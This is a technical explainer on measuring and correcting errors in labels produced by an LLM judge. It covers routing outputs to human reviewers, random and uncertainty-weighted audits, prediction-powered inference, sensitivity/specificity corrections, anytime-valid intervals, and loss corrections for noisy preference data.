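The model's estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's real error and only 0.08 with the unpredictability of the dice. Total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, so separating ignorance from unpredictability helped only modestly. Lail had also told the model which of the four kinds of description each die had, and a team labelling real outputs has no such clean signal.

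The other test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with labels from 100 people each. Lail gave the model up to ten labels per pair, and each rule then picked a tenth of the pairs for more labels. Lail scored each rule by how much it reduced the gap between the estimated and real shares, summed over the chosen pairs. Ranking by ignorance reduced the gap by 15.0, ranking by total uncertainty by 8.2, and random choice by 8.3. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, too close to 15.0 to count as worse.

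The simple rule did so well because the model gave the judge's labels about the same weight on every pair, so the model's ranking mostly followed the number of labels. Lail had planned to use a related formula for the value of one more label, rather than the ignorance score, as the main measure. That formula removed 12.7 units, and its lead over total uncertainty could have been due to chance.

This leaves the part of the method that would be useful to the company untested. Nearly all its answers have no human label, so they can't be ranked by number of labels, and the ranking would depend on how well the model estimates the judge's reliability. A simpler approach is to have two people label 50 of the 400 answers blind. The judge is probably wrong where both people agree on a different label, but where they disagree with each other, the company should check its definition first.

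### Learning when to ask a person

A team with thousands of labels can train a model to choose which cases people check. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model at the online retailer Wayfair, where a product's main image must satisfy 11 rules. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answers directly, and another reasons first at higher cost. The router, a small network trained on 6,550 labelled examples, estimates the chance that each version is right and the chance that both are wrong. It sends the image to a person if the chance that both are wrong is high or if neither version is likely to be right. Otherwise it uses the direct version unless the expected gain from reasoning justifies the extra cost.

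On 1,405 test images, the router sent 21.7% to people and reached 82.8% accuracy. A simpler confidence rule, which sent images to people when both versions stated low confidence, reached 82.0% with 20.0% reviewed. Lyu and colleagues count every reviewed image as correct, so the router's extra reviews could account for its whole lead. On the images that no person saw, accuracy was about 78.0% with the router and 77.5% with the confidence rule. The router had a clearer advantage in computing, saving 66% of the reasoning tokens compared with 55% for the confidence rule.

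Both versions failed on 51% of the images sent to people and on about 13% of the rest, so the router caught only slightly more than half of the images that both versions got wrong. The rules that both versions failed on together were always subjective, such as whether the product is the main focus, rather than objective, such as whether the image contains a person. A clearer rule would probably help more with such images than more reasoning would.

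Yi instead uses only disagreement between models, in a system for copying entries from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906. Two models read each field. If they agree, the system accepts their answer; otherwise a person decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results. With word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, the first two models would both be wrong on at most 0.4% of fields if their errors were independent.

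In a test on one page with 380 fields, two errors remained. One was the surname Taibout, which the page splits with a hyphen. Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout", so the system accepted that reading. The models in the second pair disagreed, and the person checking them chose "Taitbout" over "Taihout". The two results matched, so the final reviewer never saw the mistake. All the readers worked from the same unclear print, so adding more models would not have made their errors independent.

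### Finding confident mistakes

The judge's highest-confidence group has the lowest error rate, but it is so large that it contains about 467 of the 1,400 wrong labels, more than the 433 in the lowest-confidence group. A team that checks only doubtful labels will never find the errors in the highest-confidence group, and may become more confident in its labeller as a result.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains how classifiers come to make confident mistakes. If all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown, a classifier can learn to use colour alone and confidently call a white dog a cat. Training on automatic labels may make the problem worse. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German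 TikTok comments. The share of mistakes made with confidence above 0.90 was 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels, 11% to 30% for those trained on labels from GPT-5.2, and 21% to 39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5.

Software that searches for label errors can miss mistakes that recur throughout the data. A common method trains a model on the labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), this method fails on a collection of 400,000 labelled document images. Nobody had specified the boundaries between the categories, so the same kinds of error recur, and the model learns to assign the wrong labels a high probability.

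Random checks of confident labels don't rely on the labeller's confidence scores to find mistakes. Suppose the company uses 100 of its 400 checks this way. Those checks should find about 7 mistakes, instead of about 32 among the lowest-scoring labels, which lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. But they give the company a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a given kind of mistake if it affects 3% of the confident labels, and a 63% chance if it affects 1%. The calibration set already contains 14 mistakes among its confident labels, but the company has to keep that set for testing.

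Samples of confident labels are often too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. In Yi's larger dataset, reviewers checked 60 fields on which the models agreed and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or about 550 of the roughly 11,000 agreed fields. Before this check, Yi had dropped 150 of the 210 text columns, including those on which the models often disagreed. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident labels and all 24 labels picked at random from the rest. The true error rate among the rest could still be almost 12%.

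*AudioProcessBench* (2026) used a larger sample, 200 reasoning traces on which two language models had agreed. It reports that the two human reviewers agreed with each other about the position of errors over 95% of the time, but this doesn't show how many of the models' labels were wrong.

Once random checks have found some confident mistakes, a team can look for similar ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues sort confident outputs into groups with similar features and scores, check one output from each group, and then keep choosing the group with the highest value of

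$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

In this simplified form, *ū*ᵢ is the share of checks in group *i* that found a mistake, *n*ᵢ is the number of checks in that group, and *t* is the total number of checks. The second term gives more weight to groups that people have rarely checked, because a search based only on known mistakes would never find a new kind of mistake.

That second term would be too large for the company. After 100 checks spread over five groups, it is 0.68 for each group, so the difference between error rates of 2% and 12% would hardly affect the choice. The company would have to make the term much smaller or check by hand whether the mistakes share a topic.

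### Using corrections to improve the labeller

The company can gain much more if one correction changes many labels. Suppose half of the judge's 1,200 wrong "not supported" verdicts have one cause, such as applying one product's exclusions to another. Adding a sentence to the prompt that prevented this error would correct 600 labels and raise accuracy from 86% to 92%, while correcting 400 labels directly would raise it to at most 90%.

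*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) used a model's errors to find gaps in the written labelling instructions. In two applications, revising the instructions reduced the targeted errors. Some revisions also helped other models, while others worked for only one model.

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model wrote programs that grade the relevance of search results, then revised each program after seeing its mistakes on 16 labelled passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement with human labels on other passages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, changed by no more than 0.006. Guidelines drawn from ten labelled topics lowered agreement on other topics by 0.017 on one dataset and 0.037 on another.

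A correction probably carries over to other answers when it fills a gap in the definition, but not when it only fixes the answers that prompted it. The company should therefore use the 400 targeted answers to write its new prompt, and the 300 calibration answers to compare that prompt with the old one.

The human labels could also be used to train a labeller, but the best rule for choosing training examples may differ from the best rule for finding mistakes. Hakimi and colleagues compared four selection rules, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, using up to 530 labels. None was reliably better than random choice, perhaps because a language model had already removed the irrelevant comments. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from one uncertainty-based rule for choosing preference pairs, and the rule made each round of training about 20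 times slower. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied the labels.

Other studies do find gains. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its methods for selecting which answers to compare led to better reward models than fixed rules did. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a new method beat the alternatives on Anthropic's human preference data. Choosing uncertain pairs worked poorly at first but caught up later, while D-optimal design, which aims for an informative spread of comparisons, started well and then stalled.

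The slow start makes sense, because a model trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) cites benchmarks in which random choice beat well-known selection rules when there were no earlier labels and the budget was small. A team that starts without labels should therefore choose its first training examples at random, and switch to uncertain ones only after the new labeller's uncertainty scores predict its mistakes better than chance.

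## Estimating how reliable the finished labels are

Suppose the company splits its 400 targeted checks evenly. Reviewers read 200 random answers from the judge's confident group, with a score of 0.98, and 200 random answers from the rest. They find 14 wrong labels in the confident group and 56 in the other. That makes 70 errors in 400 checks, or 17.5%. This overstates the error rate of the judge's labels because half the checks went to the less confident answers, which make up only a third of the dataset.

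Weighting each group by its real size removes the distortion:

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{14}{200}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{56}{200}=0.047+0.093=14.0\%$$

So about 1,400 of the 10,000 labels were wrong. Once the reviewers have corrected the 70 they found, about 1,330 errors remain, or 13.3%.

### Weighting each check by its chance of selection

The same correction works when every answer has its own probability of selection. Inverse-probability weighting counts an answer with probability π as 1/π answers:

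$$\hat e=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of labels, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if label *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. An answer with a 3% chance of selection is included in 3% of possible samples and counts 33.3 times in each, so on average it counts once. In the example, reviewers read 3% of the confident answers and 6% of the others. Each error found among the confident answers therefore counts as 33.3 errors, and each error found among the others counts as 16.7, which again gives a total of 1,400.

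The split sample gives a 95% margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 400 purely random checks. Checkers also correct 70 labels in the split sample, compared with the roughly 56 they would correct with random checks.

The team has to set and record the selection probabilities before it draws the sample. If reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious, nobody knows the probabilities. If they read only the 400 lowest-scoring answers, all the others have a zero chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a wrong label with a 0.1% chance of selection counts as 1,000 errors, so finding one would add 10 points to the company's estimated error rate. Setting a minimum probability for every answer prevents this.

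### Estimating a share from imperfect labels

Teams often want to know about the outputs rather than the labels. Suppose the company tries a cheaper assistant on another 10,000 questions and wants to know what share of its answers the manual supports. The judge labels 80% of the answers as supported. People then label 300 random answers blind.

| | People: supported | People: not supported |
|---|---|---|
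| **Judge: supported** | 210 | 30 |
| **Judge: not supported** | 12 | 48 |

The judge wrongly says yes 30 times and wrongly says no 12 times, so its share is too high by (30 − 12)/300, or 6 points. Subtracting this from 80% gives 74%. This is the simplest case of a method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which has similar corrections for quantiles and for linear and logistic regression. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate and its variance for yes-or-no labels:

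$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat y_j-y_j),\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-\Delta^2}{m}$$

Here *p* is the judge's share of "supported" verdicts, *n* is the number of answers without a human label and *m* is the number with one. For answer *j*, the judge's label is *ŷ*ⱼ and the person's is *y*ⱼ, each 1 for "supported" and 0 otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is *d*, and Δ is the average difference between the two labels, which is 0.06. The variance is 0.16/9,700 + (0.14 − 0.0036)/300 = 0.00047. The standard error is its square root, 0.0217, so the 95% margin is 4.3 points.

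The human labels alone also give 74% (222 of 300), but with a margin of 5.0 points. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the 300 human labels, so running the judge on another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval.

The plain correction gives the judge full weight, which can be too much. A tuned version, known as PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a constant λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{audit}})$$

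Here *ȳ* is the share of human labels that are "supported", *p̂* is the share of unlabelled answers that the judge labels "supported", and *p̂*_audit is the judge's share in the audit. With λ = 0 the judge doesn't affect the estimate, and with λ = 1 the result is the plain correction. The best λ for the cheaper assistant is about 0.65, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points.

Tuning makes a bigger difference for the original assistant, where 93% of answers are supported and the judge is wrong on 14% of them. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 300 random human labels. Its last row uses an older correction based on the judge's error rates.

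| Method | Cheaper assistant | Original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Judge with λ = 1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Judge with the best λ | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.5 | 6.8 |

For the original assistant, adding the judge's labels without tuning gives a worse estimate than ignoring them. None of these methods corrects the reviewers' mistakes.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

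The older correction dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of supported answers that the judge calls supported, here 210/222 or 0.946. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of unsupported answers that it calls unsupported, 48/78 or 0.615. If the true share is θ, the judge's share is *p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀). Solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.80+0.615-1}{0.946+0.615-1}=0.74$$

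The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The margin is so wide because dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the same random audit and large samples, even the untuned prediction-powered estimate always has a lower variance.

The advantage of sensitivity and specificity is that neither depends on how common supported answers are. In principle, the company could therefore measure both once and reuse them for every later assistant without new human labels. It could also measure them on a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported answers, which would give a much better estimate of specificity.

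Reusing the judge's sensitivity and specificity assumes that it makes mistakes at the same rates on every assistant's answers. On the original assistant, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.714. With these values, the formula gives 88% for the cheaper assistant, which is 14 points too high. The company should therefore use the tuned prediction-powered estimate whenever people can label a random sample of the outputs being assessed. It should reuse old sensitivity and specificity values only if it can't get new labels and has checked that both stay stable across assistants.

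### Comparing two models

The judge accepts 83% of the original assistant's answers and 80% of the cheaper one's, a difference of 3 points. According to the human labels, the difference is 19 points, plus or minus about 5. The judge understates the difference because it rejects many good answers from the original assistant and accepts many bad ones from the cheaper one. Correcting the cheaper assistant's figure with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the original assistant's answers would give a difference of 5 points.

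*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found worse distortions when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
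| Sensitivity and specificity, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity and specificity, one set per model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, one set per model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction makes the judge's error much larger and puts the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The judge's Youden's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The prediction-powered estimate has the right direction but is about 10 points too high. A second judge gave nearly the same overestimate (+13.7). With judges this weak, the estimate depends mostly on the human labels, so the overestimate probably came from an unlucky labelled sample.

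Before sharing a correction between models, a team should compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler recommends comparing *J*, but that isn't enough. In mathematics, the difference in *J* was small enough to be chance, and the shared correction still failed. The company's judge has nearly the same *J* on the original assistant (0.585) and the cheaper one (0.561), because its sensitivity is higher on the cheaper assistant and its specificity is lower.

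A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. A better model can then beat a worse one only on questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks correct answers to those questions as mistakes. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. But when Llama 3 70B, which has an accuracy of 79% on the MMLU benchmark, graded the ten leading models of July 2024, the ranking was badly out of order.

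### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also calculate how much a judge's labels can add to a random sample of human ones. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, then *m* human labels plus any number of judge labels are worth at most

$$\frac{m}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels. For yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method can do better unless it uses more information about each output. For the cheaper assistant ρ² is 0.38, so 300 human labels become worth at most 483. For the original assistant ρ² is 0.16, and 300 labels become worth at most 356.

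Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but its agreement rate is no higher than the model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones, so only half of its flags are correct. ρ² is then 0.44, and 300 human labels combined with the judge's labels are at most as informative as 540 human labels alone. If any of the judge's 10 mistakes is a wrong answer that it accepted, ρ² is lower.

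The theorem applies to the company's original assistant, which is right 93% of the time, while the judge agrees with people 86% of the time. It doesn't apply to the cheaper assistant, although the saving there is also less than half. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A program that labelled a random 93% of the original assistant's answers "supported" and the rest unsupported would agree with people on 87% of all the answers but save no labels.

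In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges stayed below the twofold limit except when the strongest ones graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 405B also slightly passed the limit on Llama 3 70B when it gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. These models are old, but the theorem holds for any judge whenever its condition applies. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from twofold to fourfold. Judges can therefore save much more when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when a strong judge grades a small model.

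The price of each label matters too. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of judged outputs that people should also label:

$$\pi=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\times\frac{d}{\theta(1-\theta)-d}}$$

Here *c*_g is the cost of a judge's label and *c*ₕ the cost of a human one. If these are 1.2 cents and \$3, π is about 0.10 for the cheaper assistant, so once the company has about ten judge labels for each human label, it should spend further money mainly on human labels. If *d* is larger than θ(1 − θ), as it is for the original assistant, the untuned judge doesn't help and people should label the whole sample. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to several judges with different prices and chooses which of them to run on each output.

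### Choosing the audit by uncertainty

A random audit spends many human labels on answers that the judge almost certainly got right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead give uncertain outputs a higher chance of selection and use inverse-probability weights to keep the estimate unbiased:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat y_i+(y_i-\hat y_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

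Here ξᵢ is 1 if a person labels output *i* and 0 otherwise. For yes-or-no labels, the best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability that the judge is wrong. Suppose that, for the cheaper assistant too, two thirds of the judge's labels are confident, and that 7% of the confident labels and 28% of the rest are wrong. The square root of 0.28 is twice the square root of 0.07, so outputs with less confident labels should be twice as likely to be selected. Each group then gets about 150 checks, and the margin falls from 4.3 to 4.0 points.

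Confidence-driven inference uses a language model's confidence in its labels to choose which texts people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligoric, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) tested it on estimates about politeness, stance and bias in texts, and it reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case. A safeguard against poor model labels keeps the estimate at least as accurate as one from human labels alone.

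Poor uncertainty scores can cancel the gain or even widen the margin. A common rule makes a label's chance of being checked proportional to its stated probability of error. The company's judge gives its confident labels a 2% probability of error, although 7% are wrong, and gives the others 21% on average. Under this rule, only 48 of the 300 checks go to the confident labels. Each error found there has a weight of 139, and the margin grows to 5.5 points, wider than with human labels alone. Using the square root of the same overconfident scores gives a margin of 4.1 points, so much of the increase comes from the rule rather than the scores.

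Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, protect against bad scores by mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with a constant one:

$$\pi_i^{(r)}=(1-r)\,\pi_i+r\,\frac{m}{N}$$

The audit is random when *r* = 1 and follows the scores completely when *r* = 0. The method uses earlier human labels to estimate how wrong the judge is on each output. Because these estimates may be poor, it allows for a range of possible errors and picks the *r* with the lowest estimated variance in the worst case. For the company's misleading rule, an *r* of about two thirds restores the margin of 4.0 points.

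Li and colleagues tested this on a survey about a presidential candidate, using a prediction model deliberately trained on little data. Uncertainty-based sampling did worse than random sampling, and the mixture did better than both. The guarantee that the mixture is never worse than random sampling applies to large samples and requires a good estimate of the errors.

Uncertainty-based sampling may help little in practice. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the original public code on a survey from the original experiments. Purely random sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default, an even mixture of random and uncertainty-based sampling. They saw a similar pattern on two other real datasets and one synthetic dataset.

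Newer methods try to use the scores better. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that learns from data how to turn noisy scores into selection probabilities. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses each new output to label from all those still unlabelled, instead of deciding on each output in a fixed order. This method beat the fixed-order one in most tests on eight datasets, but the extra adaptivity sometimes made its results worse than those of simpler methods such as a random audit.

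Angelopoulos and colleagues find that choosing which outputs to check based on uncertainty helps when some outputs are much harder to judge than others. The company would gain at most 0.3 points from this, so it should keep its audit random. A random audit also makes it easy to use the same 300 labels for other questions, such as the error rate for one product.

### Auditing until the estimate is precise enough

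Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid if a team labels a few answers at a time and stops once the interval is narrow enough. If 3% of the labels are wrong, there is a 40% chance that the first 30 contain no errors, and the usual formula then gives an interval of zero width around an error rate of zero. Recalculating the interval is a problem even without early stopping. If the team calculates a 95% interval after every 60 labels up to 300, the chance that at least one of the five misses the true value is about 14%.

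Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a method that allows stopping at any time:

1. It sends outputs to people at a constant rate until there are at least 30 human labels.
2. From the labels so far, it learns to predict the human label for a new output from the judges' verdicts, and how uncertain that prediction is.
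3. It selects the next output with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. It updates the interval after each output, and the team stops when the interval is narrow enough.

The method computes the interval by simulating bets on the labels. For each possible value of the true share, it places bets that would be fair if that value were correct, and fixes each bet before the next label is revealed. Fair bets have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 or more, so the 95% interval excludes every value whose bets have done so. The interval remains valid however often the team checks the results.

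On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 10 points wide. The strongest alternative needed about 1,100. But the freedom to stop at any moment more than doubles the number of human labels needed here, since a team that fixed its sample size in advance could get a 95% interval of that width from about 385 random human labels, without a judge.

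The company should therefore fix its audit at 300 labels. If it wants to be able to stop early, it can plan to check the results at 150 and 300 labels, using a 97.5% interval each time, which is about 14% wider than a 95% interval. Intervals that allow constant monitoring make more sense for a service that produces and checks outputs indefinitely.

Ranking models raises a similar problem, because evaluation sites use earlier results to choose which models to compare next. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, given the uncertainty in the human votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, by Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), narrows such ranges with a judge's predictions and inverse-probability weights. They prove that if the judge is imperfect, the site must keep choosing some pairs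 at random, however many judge labels it has.

### Wrong conclusions from unchecked labelling choices

Before any of these calculations, someone has chosen a model, a prompt and a way of turning replies into labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often these choices change a study's conclusion. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the original human labels.

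The best models gave wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common mistake was to miss a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, someone who wanted a particular result could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none, and reverse a real effect in 68.3% of cases.

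Part of the 31% comes from the strict cutoff between significant and non-significant results. When a *p*-value was close to 0.05, where even a tiny change in the labels can move a result across the cutoff, nearly 70% of the conclusions were wrong. The models are also more than a year old, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. But the risk remained even with accurate models, and it was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation, so careful prompting offers little protection.

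Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. A hundred human labels avoid the model's bias but are too few to reveal small effects. Statistical corrections, including confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A wide interval around a corrected estimate often reflects real uncertainty, which only more human labels can reduce.

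### What to report with labelled data

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations with a judge, and Baumann and colleagues add rules about choices made before the analysis. Adapted to labelled outputs, a report should state:

- the quantity it estimates, such as the share of the cheaper assistant's 10,000 answers that the manual supports, and how many outputs the team left out and why
- how the team selected the outputs that people checked, with each output's probability of selection, and which of those checks it used to set prompts or thresholds
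- how many people labelled each output, whether they saw the judge's label, and their kappa before discussion
- the exact judge and prompt, every other combination the team tried, and whether it made its choice before seeing the results
- the full table of the judge's labels against people's, which gives sensitivity and specificity, separately for each model under comparison
- the uncorrected figure, the corrected one and the method of correction, here 80%, 74% and the tuned prediction-powered estimate
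- the interval and the kinds of chance it covers, here 3.9 points either way for the choice of answers, with no allowance for reviewers' mistakes
- whether the team fixed the number of human labels in advance, and if not, its rule for stopping

If sensitivity and specificity are poor or differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

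## Training on labels of mixed reliability

Suppose the company now wants to train its assistant on preference pairs. It generates two answers to each of 10,000 questions, and its judge picks the answer that the manual supports better. The judge is confident on two thirds of the pairs and wrong on 7% of those. It is wrong on 28% of the rest, which makes its overall error rate 14%. The company could drop the doubtful labels, give them less weight, train on probabilities instead of labels, or correct the training formula for the errors. It could also repeat its human labels so that they count for more, as a pipeline called RLTHF does.

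### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores contradict the label more strongly. If *z* is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser, the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss of

$$L(z)=-\ln\sigma(z)$$

For DPO, the scores are the log ratios multiplied by β. *L*(−*z*) is the loss for the opposite label. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways to allow for labels that point the wrong way with a known probability *e*, the flip rate:

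$$\text{label smoothing: }(1-e)L(z)+eL(-z)\qquad\qquad\text{unbiased: }\frac{(1-e)L(z)-eL(-z)}{1-2e}$$

With *e* = 0.14, label smoothing gives the recorded label a weight of 0.86 and the opposite label a weight of 0.14. The unbiased loss uses weights of 1.19 and −0.19 instead, so that the effects of the label errors cancel out on average.

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but random flips reduce the share of labels favouring A to 79%. Ordinary training fits a probability of 0.79, while the unbiased loss recovers 0.90. Label smoothing fits 0.71, because it moves the probability further towards one half.

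The unbiased loss varies more from label to label. The table shows the three losses when people always prefer A and the model scores A two points above B.

| Loss | Correct label | Swapped label | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Label smoothing | 0.41 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Unbiased | −0.26 | 2.52 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without label errors, but its variance is 1/(1 − 2*e*)² = 1.93 times that of the ordinary loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that training needs about that many times as much data as it would with correct labels, so the company's 10,000 labels are about as useful for training as 5,200 correct ones. At a flip rate of 40%, training would need about 25 times as much data.

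Researchers tested the losses by training a model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. With DPO, the ordinary loss scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and the unbiased loss 0.99, the same as training on correct labels. With a separate reward model, the scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so label smoothing beat the ordinary loss only in that setup. The test suits the unbiased loss because the researchers flipped the labels themselves, at random and at a single rate.

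### Dropping, weighting and softening labels

By the same formula, a label with flip rate *e* is worth about (1 − 2*e*)² correct labels if its errors are random. That is 0.74 for the confident pairs and 0.19 for the others, so the 6,667 confident labels are worth about 4,900 correct ones and the other 3,333 add only about 650. The company loses little by this measure if it drops the doubtful third. Hauptvogel and colleagues also usually got their best reward models from only the most confident weak labels. A correct human label is worth about two average judge labels, so random errors alone don't justify repeating human labels many times.

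Filtering works only if the score separates right labels from wrong ones. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), stricter filtering by the probability of the final token hardly raised the share of correct labels, while filtering by the entropy of a classifier's output raised it substantially. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes a useful control: removing the same number of labels at random and training again. If the model trained on filtered data performs no better than the control, the filter isn't picking out harmful labels.

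Weighting keeps doubtful labels but reduces their influence. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. A pair's weight is zero at a flip rate of 0.5, and above 0.5 the method can train towards the opposite label. The company should be careful about applying such a rule to single answers. Its judge's "not supported" verdicts are wrong 71% of the time, so reversing them all would label every answer "supported".

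A soft label avoids this by keeping the probability *p* that the label is right. The loss is then *pL*(*z*) + (1 − *p*)*L*(−*z*). An answer has a 29% probability of being unsupported after a "not supported" verdict and a 2.4% probability after a "supported" verdict. A model trained on these probabilities can still learn which answers are suspicious. But the probability has to reflect what the company knows about the particular output. If every label has a probability of 0.86, soft labelling is the same as label smoothing.

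### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Random errors make a reward model less certain without pushing it towards a particular wrong answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels replaced by random ones, 75.7% with half replaced, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced.

A judge that favours long answers does more harm than one that makes random errors at the same rate. Suppose the shorter answer is better in half of the company's pairs. The judge is always right when the longer answer is better, but it also picks the longer answer in 28% of the other pairs. The flip rate is still 14%, but the longer answer now wins 64% of the labels instead of 50%. A reward model trained on these labels learns to favour length itself, and more labels from the same judge make it learn this bias more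 precisely.

The unbiased loss makes the bias worse because it treats flips as equally common in both kinds of pair. It turns 64% into (0.64 − 0.14)/0.72 = 69%.

Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns biases that depend on human raters' state, gives the example of a preference for one kind of answer that shifts from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a lead of only 0.12 points. But the usual RLHF objective, when fully optimised, multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(lead/β), where β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a model that produced both kinds of answer equally often before training would produce the favoured kind 77% of the time afterwards.

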